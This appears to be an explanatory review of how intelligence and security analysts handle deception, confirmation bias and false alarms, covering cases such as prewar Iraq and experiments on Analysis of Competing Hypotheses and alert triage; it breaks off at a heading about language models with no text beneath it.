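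Whaley calculated that attackers postponed about 44% of the operations for which they had set a date. A spy who accurately reports the planned date will therefore often seem wrong, and some excellent sources lost credibility this way shortly before they gave their final warnings.

### Iraq, 2002 and 2003

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. Some agencies dissented on the nuclear question. The analysts had reports of suspicious purchases, including aluminum tubes that most agencies thought were for enriching uranium. They also had claims from an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, about mobile biological weapons laboratories.

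They had little recent evidence of the weapons themselves, but Iraq's record gave them reason not to find this reassuring. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had discovered that Iraq's nuclear program was more advanced than US intelligence had thought, and Iraq had concealed its biological program for years. When inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no stockpiles, many officials assumed that Iraq had again hidden them well.

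The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear program in 1991. It found some old chemical munitions but no sign of renewed production. In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all of their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. It criticized analysts for explaining away the lack of evidence as Iraqi deception. Analysts had been deceived, but by Curveball, a source who invented his story that the weapons existed.

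A likelihood ratio shows why it is a mistake to treat a failed search as evidence of hidden weapons. A search will certainly find no weapons if none exist, and may or may not find them if they do. A failed search is therefore never more probable if the weapons exist than if they don't, so it can never by itself be evidence for them. It lowers the odds that they exist unless concealment is perfect, in which case the odds stay the same.

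Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the weapons exist, and thinks each inspection would have a 20% chance of finding them if they did. After ten independent inspections that find nothing, she should be only about 49% sure. Real inspections are not independent, because a government that hides weapons well from one team may hide them from the next. But an analyst who remains at 90% is assuming that the inspections had no chance of success. Two decades earlier, Heuer had recommended that analysts ask how likely they would be to have seen something by now if the hypothesis were true.

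The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the Iraq intelligence failure for the CIA, argued that better analysis in 2002 would have made the agencies less certain that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but would not have led them to conclude that it had none. Iraq's past behavior made concealment plausible, and its government had given an incomplete account of what it had destroyed.

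### The cost of suspicion

German analysts in 1944 were not suspicious enough of their evidence, while American analysts in 2002 were too quick to suspect Iraqi deception. Analysts can't tell from general advice to be alert whether they are about to be too trusting or too suspicious.

Whaley describes ten cases in which an army's detailed plans for an attack reached the enemy. Five sets of plans were fakes, and the recipients believed all five. The other five were genuine, and the recipients rejected four of them as fakes. They were right in only one case out of ten, probably fewer than they would have got right by guessing. Daniel and colleagues suggest that the genuine plans seemed too good to be true, while the deceivers had taken care to make the loss of the fake ones look plausible.

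This result does not establish a 90% error rate. A defender who believes a genuine plan prepares for the attack and is no longer surprised by it. That case would qualify for Whaley's collection of strategic cases only if the attacker also used deception. If Whaley drew the ten cases from that collection, he would have left out many of the defenders' successes. The finding is still good evidence that people discard genuine windfalls.

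In November 1977, Egyptian President Anwar Sadat announced that he wanted to visit Jerusalem. Israeli military intelligence, which had failed to foresee his attack four years earlier, judged that the offer was most likely a deception to hide preparations for another. Sadat made the visit, and Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979.

Once an analyst assumes deception, almost any evidence can fit that assumption. Heuer's example is Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet intelligence officer who defected to the United States in 1964. Some CIA officers believed Moscow had sent him. They could treat accurate information from him as something Moscow had sacrificed to make him credible, and inaccurate information as proof that he was lying. The CIA confined him for more than three years before it accepted him as genuine.

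General suspicion also makes an analyst more dependent on what she already believes. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance of an attack and receives a report that, taken at face value, is 30 times as probable if an attack is coming. She should raise her estimate to 77%. If she suspects the report was planted and treats it as only twice as probable, she gets 18%. Her estimate barely moves, which protects her if the report is false but could leave her unprepared for an attack if it is true. Heuer warns that in practice she will probably suspect the reports that contradict her view, which are the ones most likely to expose a deception designed to reinforce it.

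Most of what an adversary says may be true. In the summer of 1968, the Soviet Union announced military exercises in Eastern Europe to cover its preparations for invading Czechoslovakia. Many US analysts reported the preparations as exercises. Davis and Grabo explain that such announcements had always been accurate before. An analyst who rejected every one would have been wrong every time until 1968. Some analysts still described the exercises as real in reviews written after the invasion, which is harder to excuse.

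### Whether some failures are unavoidable

Abraham Ben-Zvi studied five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor and October 1973, and found that the victims had always discounted signs of an attack because these conflicted with their assumptions about the enemy. He recommended giving such signs more weight. Heuer thinks this may be good advice, but objects that Ben-Zvi looked only at failures and left out the occasions when analysts correctly dismissed similar signs as a bluff or a maneuver. Following Ben-Zvi's advice would prevent some surprises and produce more false alarms, but nobody knows how many of each.

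Richard Betts, another political scientist, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable. The evidence is often ambiguous, so an honest analyst can't always reach a clear answer, and a leader may ignore her if she does. He argued that the usual remedies also create problems. Assuming the worst is expensive and can provoke the enemy. If an agency appoints a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view, people soon treat his objections as a ritual and ignore them. If he is persuasive, he may talk them out of a correct judgment.

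Betts's argument makes it unreasonable to expect a perfect record, but it doesn't excuse every failure. The inspections in Iraq should have lowered analysts' confidence even if the evidence could not settle the question. Heuer expects only gradual improvement. He recommends that analysts write down several hypotheses, including deception, and ask whether each piece of evidence is more probable under one than under another. For problems too large for one person, he suggests a separate staff to work out what the evidence would mean if the enemy were practicing deception. Heuer reports no test of whether either proposal reduces errors.

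Whaley was more hopeful, although his own data suggested that even skilled deceivers were easy to deceive. He noticed that analysts who identified dummy tanks or camouflaged guns used the discovery only to correct their count of the real ones. He found no case where they had plotted the dummies on a map to see where the enemy wanted them to look. A cluster of fake tanks is good evidence about the enemy's plans if analysts recognize them as fakes. The Germans had little chance of recognizing them in 1944, when they could seldom fly reconnaissance over England and relied heavily on agents who worked for the British.

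## Experiments on confirmation bias in intelligence analysts

Experimenters can ask participants what they believed before a report arrived and how much weight they gave it, which histories of surprise attacks seldom record. In 1989, Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner had pairs of Army intelligence analysts predict which of three routes an enemy would attack along. The pairs then received three batches of 15 reports. In each batch, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral.

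The reports gave the analysts no reason to prefer either of the two routes, but the analysts tended to grow more confident in the one they had chosen. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) recount in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* that the analysts usually recognized when a report contradicted their view, but gave it less weight than a supporting report and sometimes dismissed it as enemy deception.

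### The USS Iowa experiment

Cheikes and colleagues, mostly at the research organization MITRE, tried to reproduce this result with a more complicated case. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) later published the same experiment in a journal under the same title, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

The case was a real explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa in April 1989. Participants considered whether a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction had caused a spark of static electricity, or a gun captain had planted an incendiary device to kill himself and others. Nobody has conclusively established the cause, so the experiment could measure bias but not accuracy.

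The 24 participants were volunteers from a large research company. Half had worked as intelligence analysts, for a median of 9.5 years. They read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds of 15, and after each round they divided 100 points among the three explanations according to how likely each seemed. They also scored, from −2 to +2, how strongly each piece of evidence contradicted or supported each explanation.

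To measure bias, the researchers correlated the points participants gave an explanation after one round with how strongly they scored the next round's evidence as supporting it. If participants weighed new evidence independently of their existing beliefs, the correlation would be about zero. It was 0.31 overall, 0.23 for participants with intelligence experience and 0.47 for those without. A correlation of 0.23 means that participants whose confidence in an explanation was one standard deviation above average tended to score the next round's evidence as supporting it 0.23 standard deviations more strongly than average.

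Participants scored evidence as supporting an explanation that the researchers thought it contradicted, or the reverse, in only 14 of 984 ratings. Their bias was mostly in how strongly they thought the evidence counted. For example, a participant might give +2 to evidence for her favored explanation and +1 to equally strong evidence for another. This kind of bias is hard for a colleague to catch because each score looks defensible by itself.

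The correlation doesn't prove that earlier beliefs caused the later scores. An engineer who finds arguments about static electricity persuasive may favor that explanation after the first round and score it highly in the second for the same reason. All participants read the same evidence in the same rounds, so the experiment can't separate confirmation bias from a lasting preference for one kind of argument. To separate them, the researchers would have had to randomly vary which explanation the early evidence favored.

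The difference between experienced and inexperienced participants is also uncertain. Cheikes and colleagues report a p-value of 0.05 for it, but they treated each group's 108 observations as if they came from 108 people. Each group had only 12 people, who supplied the data for nine correlations. Correcting for this raises the p-value to about 0.09, even if we assume the nine correlations were independent.

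### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Heuer's advice to write down several hypotheses became a formal technique called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). An analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. She scores how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis, often from −2 to +2, and discards evidence that doesn't help tell the hypotheses apart. She then adds up only the negative scores and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

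The last step can give strange results. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example in which a hypothesis that four pieces of evidence strongly support and one strongly contradicts loses to a hypothesis with almost no support and one mild contradiction. The rule is meant to stop analysts from collecting support for a favored hypothesis without noticing that the same evidence fits its rivals, but it also ignores support that the rivals don't share.

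Intelligence agencies widely adopted Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) before anyone had tested it much. After the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's weapons, a 2004 US law required analysts to use structured techniques, of which ACH is one of the best known.

Cheikes and colleagues had randomly assigned half of their participants to a short ACH tutorial. These are the correlations between earlier belief and later scores, with the number of people in brackets:

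| | Without ACH | With ACH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No intelligence experience | 0.77 (5) | 0.19 (7) |
| Intelligence experience | 0.18 (7) | 0.30 (5) |

ACH seems to have greatly reduced bias in people without experience, and not at all in the analysts. But the 0.77 comes from only five people, who also scored the evidence at a different time from the ACH group. People using ACH scored each piece as they read it, while the others scored all 60 pieces at the end, when they had already settled on a conclusion. The researchers found no sign that this delay mattered among the experienced participants. They didn't check the inexperienced ones, because they couldn't have separated the effect of the delay from the effect of ACH.

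### Fifty British analysts and four tribes

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a larger test with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization, who had an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them received half a day of ACH training and had to use the technique. The other half could work as they liked and received the training afterwards.

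The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about the man, such as his age group and the languages he spoke, along with how common each characteristic was in each tribe. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, gives a correct answer if we treat the facts as independent within each tribe:

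| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH chose Conda, the correct option, as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. About a third of each group was right, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of ACH runs from about 24 percentage points worse to 29 points better, so the experiment can't rule out a useful benefit or serious harm.

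The analysts' written notes show more about how they reached their answers:

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how well each fact told the tribes apart | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Counted only evidence that fitted a tribe | 1 of 25 | 4 of 20 |
| Counted evidence both for and against | 19 of 25 | 16 of 20 |
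| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed ACH's rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis. Fourteen of the untrained analysts drew a table with the same layout without being told to, which also makes the two groups harder to compare. The experiment shows what happens when an organization trains its analysts in ACH, but it is a weak test of how much the technique would help people who followed it exactly.

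The puzzle was particularly hard to solve with ACH because the technique has no step for considering the tribes' shares of the population, which decide the answer here. An analyst who combined the 12 facts perfectly but ignored those shares would put Acanda first, at 36%, and Conda second, at 33%, even though Acanda is the least likely of the four tribes.

Counting only contradictions doesn't help either. If an analyst scores a fact −2 for a tribe when 10% of its members share the man's characteristic, and −1 when 25% do, all four tribes end up with −7. In practice, 20 of the 25 analysts using ACH ranked at least two tribes as equally likely, compared with 3 of the 16 in the other group.

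Dhami and colleagues expect defenders of ACH to object that real intelligence problems are less tidy, but they see no reason for the technique to work better on a harder problem. Their reply is fair about accuracy but less convincing about confirmation bias, which ACH is supposed to counter. Analysts received all the facts about the fictional man at once and had no earlier theory to defend, so there was little confirmation bias for ACH to remove.

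### Correcting the answers afterwards

Mandel and colleagues analyzed the probabilities that the same 50 analysts gave for each tribe. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% with ACH and 154% without it. Analysts who used ACH were much better at judging which facts were useful, but their probabilities were no more accurate.

The researchers then tried two statistical corrections. They adjusted each analyst's four probabilities as little as possible to make them add up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% become 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. They also averaged the adjusted figures across analysts. The table gives the average distance from the correct probabilities and includes, for comparison, two answers that require no analysis.

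| Source of the four probabilities | Average error, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Random numbers | 33 |
| Analysts using ACH | 26 |
| Analysts not using ACH | 21 |
| All analysts, adjusted to add up to 100% | 15 |
| 25% for every tribe | 13.5 |
| Each tribe's share of the population | 9.5 |
| Average of all 50 adjusted answers | 9 |

The difference between the two groups of analysts could easily be due to chance. The adjustment cut the average error by 35%, and combining it with averaging cut the error by 61%. But ignoring all the evidence and giving each of the four possibilities 25% would have been more accurate than the typical adjusted answer, and using the population shares would have been nearly as accurate as the average of all 50 analysts.

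Averaging the analysts' answers still reduced their error. Mandel and colleagues found that averaging reduced the error of random answers by a similar amount, so most of that gain came from smoothing out extreme numbers. But averaging the analysts' answers also ranked the tribes more accurately, which averaging random answers did not do. Copying the population shares would have ranked the wrong tribe, Dengo, first.

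### A disguised Iraq case and the possibility of deception

Martha Whitesmith tested ACH on a more realistic problem, a disguised version of the intelligence on Iraq's biological and nuclear weapons. She ran the experiment in 2016, according to ScienceGate's *serial position effects*, and published it in an article and a book. Her participants were seven British intelligence staff and 39 staff or students of King's College London, according to a reader's notes on the annotation site Hypothesis (2024).

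The version of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) that the British government taught its analysts had no significant effect on how many participants showed confirmation bias or gave undue weight to evidence because of its place in the sequence. Whitesmith's experiment had about a 78% chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations) but only a 45% chance of detecting a medium one (0.5), so it may have missed a modest benefit. Only seven participants were intelligence staff, so the experiment also provides little evidence about professionals.

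Whitesmith also found that the possibility of deception or dishonesty influenced participants' judgments of how credible information was more than any other factor. This was a sensible concern in a case modeled on Iraq, where Curveball had invented his story. But the finding doesn't show whether participants suspected the right reports. Suspicion can also help people keep a mistaken belief, as it may have done for the Army analysts who dismissed contradictory reports as deception.

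ACH gave these participants little help with the problem. They recorded how credible they thought each item was, but their version of ACH didn't explain how to judge credibility and left these ratings out of the final scores. The issue didn't arise in the tribes puzzle, because the captured man had taken a truth serum and analysts could assume that everything he said was accurate.

### Whether analysts deserve their reputation

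In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (2024), Dhami, Belton and colleagues argue that analysts are less biased than they are reputed to be. Their two studies used short puzzles with two hypotheses and 12 pieces of evidence, each labeled as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. In one puzzle, a person who counted only supporting evidence would choose hypothesis A, while one who also considered contradicting evidence would choose B.

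The first study tested whether the layout of the evidence matters. The participants were 161 staff and students at a British university, and 57% chose A. Most people who saw the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns chose B. Most of those who saw a paragraph of text or ACH's layout, which puts the hypotheses in columns, chose A. Putting the hypotheses in rows may therefore reduce bias, perhaps because people can read across all the evidence on one hypothesis before moving to the next. The participants were mostly young students, so this may not hold for analysts.

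In the second study, 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets worked on the puzzles in ACH's layout. The researchers combined each person's answers to two puzzles to tell which evidence they had used. Forty-one used evidence both for and against the hypotheses, 12 used only supporting evidence, and nine used only contradicting evidence, as ACH recommends. Most also changed their answer when the researchers changed how credible the evidence was. Those who had used both kinds of evidence did so 98% of the time, compared with 33% for those who had used only contradicting evidence.

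This is good evidence that most of these analysts don't simply ignore contradictions, and the British analysts' notes support that conclusion. Forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts made in their real work also count against analysts' reputation for confirmation bias. These forecasts were well calibrated but somewhat underconfident, whereas we would expect people who overvalue support for their own views to be overconfident.

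But an analyst can use all the evidence and still weigh it unfairly. Suppose she slightly prefers one of two hypotheses and receives five reports for it and five against, each of which should change the odds by a factor of three. The reports should cancel out. If she lets each opposing report change the odds by a factor of only two, her odds for the preferred hypothesis end up 7.6 times as high as they should be (3⁵/2⁵). She would count as balanced in the Dutch study, but the Iowa experiment was designed to detect this mistake.

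| Experiment | Could participants form a view before seeing all the evidence? | What counted as bias | Result for people with intelligence training or experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Army routes | Yes | Giving less weight to contradictory reports | Bias found |
| USS Iowa | Yes | Scoring new evidence in line with earlier beliefs | Correlation of 0.23 |
| British tribes | No | Counting only supporting evidence | 4 of 20 without ACH |
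| Dutch puzzles | No | Counting only supporting evidence | 12 of 62 |

Both sets of findings can be right because the experiments measured different things. In the experiments that found bias, participants formed a view first, and researchers then measured how they weighed new evidence. The more reassuring experiments presented all the evidence together and tested whether participants left out a whole category of it. Analysts usually receive reports over weeks or months, so the Army and Iowa experiments are closer to the job in this respect, but they are small and old.

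Differences between the participants may also explain some of the disagreement. The reader on Hypothesis suggests that decades of exposure to Heuer's ideas may have made analysts less biased. Whitesmith, however, reviewed earlier experiments and found no compelling evidence that confirmation bias affects intelligence analysis differently from other kinds of analysis. No experiment has given the same analysts both kinds of test. Doing so would show how many analysts who use all the evidence still favor their first guess when they weigh it.

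## Security analysts sorting real attacks from false alarms

Unlike intelligence analysts, who may wait years for the attack they are watching for, security analysts have to judge a stream of possible attacks every day. Security operations centers (SOCs) usually divide this work into tiers. Tier 1 analysts, who are often fairly junior, decide which alerts deserve a closer look and pass those on to more experienced colleagues.

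Suppose that an employee's account logs in from Seattle and, less than two hours later, from Moscow. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *‘Give Me Structure’*, sort the evidence an analyst might look for into four kinds, which suggest a sequence like this:

1. A detection rule raises an alert, because nobody can travel that far in two hours.
2. The analyst checks whether the alert is relevant to the organization at all.
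3. She looks for related alerts, such as earlier ones about the same account.
4. She gathers context from other logs. The employee may have used a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a login seem to come from another country.
5. She looks for evidence that an attack took place and succeeded, such as a large download after the Moscow login.
6. She dismisses the alert or escalates it to tier 2.

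Kersten and colleagues write that, in practice, tier 1 analysts rely mainly on tacit knowledge and differ greatly in what they check.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that a company's network produces a million events a day, of which 20 belong to attacks. A very good detector flags 99% of the attack events and only one in 1,000 of the harmless ones. It raises about 20 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones, so 98% of its alerts are false. The general formula is

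share of alerts that are real = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of events that belong to attacks, h is the detector's hit rate and f is its false-alarm rate. When attacks are rare, even a small f swamps the real alerts. To make half of its alerts real, this detector could flag only about one harmless event in 50,000.

Real figures can be even more lopsided. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analyzed 115.6 million network alerts from a US supercomputing center between 2018 and 2022. The center's monitoring tool raised 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% of them were related to successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were benign triggers, meaning the tool had correctly detected activity that was legitimate.

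A single attack can set off many alerts, however. Even 0.01% of the total is more than 11,000 alerts, but the center recorded only 11 successful attacks in those years. One of them, a break-in through a database server in November 2021, set off about 1,100 alerts. An analyst who wrongly dismisses one alert may therefore get many more chances to catch the same attacker. But nobody could have detected four of the 11 attacks from the network alerts.

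These data don't provide a miss rate for analysts, because an attack that nobody ever noticed would not be on the list.

### What "99% false positives" means

People who write about alert triage often say that 99% of alerts are false positives. One source is *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), which surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. The figure in its title comes from one interviewee's remark, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives", rather than from a count of alerts. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), a paper on AI agents for triage, nevertheless cites the study for "false-positive rates approaching 99%".

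Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that the analyst mostly meant benign triggers, which are alarms correctly set off by harmless activity. For example, a rule may correctly report that a computer runs an outdated version of Java that the company knowingly keeps because another program needs it. One interviewee's customer sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", and "drop table" is also a database command for deleting data. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, and the analysts couldn't switch the rule off because they needed it to detect real attacks.

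The distinction may explain why an earlier interview study found that analysts didn't consider false positives a major problem. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 of 20 practitioners agreed their tools frequently produce false positives, but only six thought current intrusion detection systems were inadequate. Estimates varied a lot. One respondent said one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

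Recognizing a benign trigger depends more on knowing the organization than on knowing about attacks. One team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company before learning that the customer had just bought that company. A person or model without that background could reason correctly and still escalate the alert.

### The Cry Wolf experiment

If most alerts are false, analysts might start to ignore the real ones. William Roden and Lucas Layman of the University of North Carolina Wilmington built a simulated triage system and used it to test this in fall 2019. *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) describes the system and its alerts, and *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) gives the full results. Both papers are about the same experiment, so the second is not a replication of the first.

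The researchers recruited 52 people through email lists for computing students, two security courses and the university's IT security office, and excluded one who failed an attention check. Each participant judged 50 alerts about impossible travel, like the one from Seattle and Moscow. Each alert showed the two cities, the number of successful and failed logins, the type of internet provider, the time between logins and the probability that the user had a VPN. A "playbook" explained how to interpret these details.

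The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a set of alerts in which either 50% or 86% were false. They didn't tell participants the rate or whether their answers were right.

| | 50% false | 86% false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 25 | 26 |
| Real attacks and false alarms in the set | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
| Real attacks escalated (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| False alarms escalated (worked out from the means) | 28% | 23% |
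| Escalations that were real attacks (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Correct decisions (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Layman and Roden emphasize that the share of escalations that were real attacks fell from 80% in the 50% group to 33% in the 86% group. Almost all of this fall occurred because real attacks made up a smaller share of the 86% group's alerts. If that group had escalated real and false alerts at the same rates as the 50% group, each analyst would have escalated about 5.5 real attacks and 12 false alarms, and 31% of their escalations would have been real, slightly below the actual 33%.

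Discrimination (d′) and the decision threshold (c) are more informative. Calculated from the group averages, d′ was about 1.4 with 50% false alarms and 1.2 with 86%, while c rose from −0.1 to +0.1. Participants who saw fewer attacks may have become a little more reluctant to escalate. But the difference in detected attacks was not statistically significant (p = 0.098), and the 69% detection rate comes from only seven attacks, so the experiment leaves open whether false alarms cause misses.

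The difference in time was clearer, with the 86% group taking about 40% longer. Perhaps they had to work harder to check alerts, or saw too few attacks to learn what one looks like. They also had more false alarms to judge, and a false alarm may take longer to judge than a real attack. To explain the whole difference, it would have to take about three times as long (roughly 24 seconds against 7 or 8). Layman and Roden don't report separate times for false alarms and real attacks.

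Some errors had causes other than the false-alarm rate. Roden and Layman found that several false alarms involving mobile phones misled many participants in the 50% group. A traveler's phone may first connect through its home country, which makes one person seem to be in two places. The playbook explained this near the end, where participants may have missed or forgotten it.

### When attacks are rarer still

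Even in the 86% group, one alert in seven was a real attack, far more than in the supercomputing data. *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested rates as low as 1% in a simulated office job. Participants handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, a pattern psychologists call the prevalence effect.

At that rate, each person saw only three attacks, and checking email is a different task from triage. The result is still the best evidence here that rarity leads people to miss attacks. Layman and Roden suggest that their own experiment found no clear effect because its attacks weren't rare enough.

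Sawyer and Hancock warn that better automation makes people worse at catching whatever gets past it. This applies to an email filter, which removes attacks and so makes the remaining ones rarer. A better alert detector instead removes false alarms, so attacks make up a larger share of what the analyst sees.

Seeing few threats in training can also make people worse at detecting them. Layman and Roden describe a 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues, who trained people on alerts of which either 52% or 12% were threats, then tested everyone on a set with 32%. Those who had trained with more threats caught more of them and raised fewer false alarms. A lower threshold for calling an alert a threat would have increased both, so they had apparently learned to tell threats from harmless activity better.

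### Removing the irrelevant alerts

*SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) tested whether analysts find more attacks when they get fewer irrelevant alerts. The participants were 124 master's students in 63 groups, mostly pairs. They used the software of a real university security operations center, and the researchers fed it recorded network traffic and two synthetic attacks.

About half of the groups, chosen at random, worked with the software's default rules. For the others, the researchers switched off 2,753 of the 19,731 active rules, mainly ones that flagged policy violations such as using chat programs or the anonymity network Tor. The university allowed these activities, so the alerts were irrelevant to its security operations center. Neither attack triggered any of the disabled rules, so every group could see the same evidence of the attacks.

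One attack imitated Mirai, malware that guesses passwords to take over devices, and set off several high-priority alerts. The other exploited a flaw in the Exim mail server and set off just one. After 50 minutes, each group could report up to five suspicious incidents.

| Groups that reported | Default rules (32 groups) | Fewer rules (31 groups) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Mirai attack | 10 (31%) | 12 (39%) |
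| The Exim attack | 9 (28%) | 17 (55%) |
| Both | 1 | 7 |
| Neither | 14 | 9 |

Removing irrelevant alerts nearly doubled the share of groups that found the Exim attack. Rosso and colleagues describe the groups without those alerts as three times more likely to report it, but three is the ratio of the odds, not of the probabilities. Their p-value of 0.03 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.045, which is a little weaker as evidence. The difference for Mirai could easily be due to chance.

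Groups with fewer rules submitted 60 mistaken reports (reports about something other than the two attacks), compared with 54 from the default groups. They may just have had time to write more. They were no better at working out what an attacker had done once they had found the attack.

The setting encouraged over-reporting. The students knew there would be at least one attack, earned extra credit for identifying an attacker and lost nothing for a false report. Yet more than a third of all groups found neither attack. Because the students expected an attack, a belief that attacks are rare can't explain the misses. Inexperience and lack of time are more likely reasons, and both make the miss rate a poor estimate of how often professionals miss attacks.

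### Tests of working analysts

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, tested 12 full-time analysts on six cases from their own security operations center (SOC). The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes for all six. They got 60 of 72 decisions right, but gave a correct explanation for only 22.

Two of the six cases were real attacks. Analysts wrongly dismissed them in four of 24 decisions (about 17%) and left another decision blank. Because it comes from only two attacks, this miss rate is weak evidence of how often analysts would miss others. Security tools had also blocked both attacks before the analysts saw them, so an analyst might have recognized the danger and still considered the matter closed. One participant wrote of an alert, "action was prevented, it is OK".

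Even the answers counted as correct are open to some doubt. The researchers classified a case involving a Windows connectivity check as a false alarm, but a footnote says the computer should never have produced this traffic and calls the case a true alarm. Three analysts lost a point for escalating it.

The poor explanations suggest that analysts often relied on what looked normal. In a case about software developers' network traffic, 11 of 12 analysts correctly dismissed the alert, but only one could explain why it was harmless. This shortcut works well unless an attacker's activity also looks normal. However, some analysts may have known the reason but expressed it badly, and most thought they had too little time.

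Moosmann and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of people working in security operations centers (SOCs) or related jobs. Only 14 of the studies made clear that all participants were SOC professionals. They found only one earlier study that asked participants both to judge alerts and to justify their decisions. In that study (Kersten and others, 2024), four analysts judged ten alerts each and got 36 of 40 right. Three of the four errors were on alerts that should have been escalated.

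The 2023 experiment by Kersten and colleagues was larger, with ten tier 1 analysts who made 80 judgments each. Those who followed a structured process for gathering evidence were 2.5 times as likely to reach an accurate assessment, though this figure is presumably an odds ratio. However, a tier 2 analyst from the same SOC had drafted the process and apparently also decided which assessments were correct. Analysts who followed the process may have matched that person's answers partly because they were copying that person's way of thinking.

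### Why an analyst dismisses a real attack

In 2013, attackers stole customers' credit card data from the US retailer Target. A new detection tool had raised an alarm, and analysts in Bangalore had passed it on to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Wei and colleagues cite this as an example of alert fatigue, but the team's inaction alone doesn't show that fatigue was the cause.

Fatigue means an analyst judges the same alert worse after hours of triage than she would have when fresh. To measure it, researchers could give analysts equally difficult alerts at the start and end of a shift. The Cry Wolf, SAIBERSOC and Moosmann tasks all took less than an hour, so they don't measure fatigue over an eight-hour shift. Cry Wolf participants sped up during the task, but they may have been tired, better practiced or less trusting of the alarms. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they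 lose trust in alarms that nobody explains to them.

A wrong dismissal can also be a sensible decision with an unlucky result. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, give a standard formula for the probability of an attack above which an analyst should escalate:

t* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing an attack is ten times as bad as escalating a false alarm, an analyst should escalate any alert with at least about a 9% chance of being real. Suppose she has 1,000 alerts that each have a 1% chance. Dismissing them all would miss about ten attacks, which is as bad as 100 false alarms, while escalating them all would produce about 990 false alarms. She is right to dismiss them all, even though about ten are real. If missing an attack is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.1% and she should escalate every alert.

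Confirmation bias is a mistake in weighing evidence. Suppose a company's own security scanner has set off 50 alerts this month, all harmless. An analyst who starts out thinking the 51st is probably harmless too is using the base rate properly. If she then finds that the scanner has contacted an unfamiliar server abroad, but discounts this because she has already decided the alert is routine, she is biased. Both habits can lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack, so a count of missed attacks doesn't show which one was responsible.

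An experimenter could test for confirmation bias by giving all analysts the same logs, showing half the analysts a colleague's note that the alert is "probably the scanner again", and asking everyone how strongly each log entry points to an attack. If the two groups reached different final decisions, that alone wouldn't prove bias, because the note may be relevant information. It would be much better evidence if they also rated an entry unrelated to the scanner differently.

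None of these experiments included such a test. Cry Wolf and the email study isolate the effect of how common attacks are, but participants could miss more attacks when attacks are rare either because their threshold for calling something an attack is higher or because their attention wanders. SAIBERSOC isolates the effect of removing irrelevant alerts, which both reduces the workload and makes attacks a larger share of the alerts. Roden and Layman planned to use their system in 2020 to study anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first estimate, which would have come closer to testing for confirmation bias.

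The two experiments that varied the mix of alerts had 175 participants. All 124 in SAIBERSOC were students, and most of the 51 in Cry Wolf probably were too, judging by how they were recruited. The three accuracy tests with working analysts had 26 participants in total. None of the five experiments planted false log entries or gave analysts a misleading story about an alert, so they don't measure how often either would fool a security analyst.

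## Language models given misleading context

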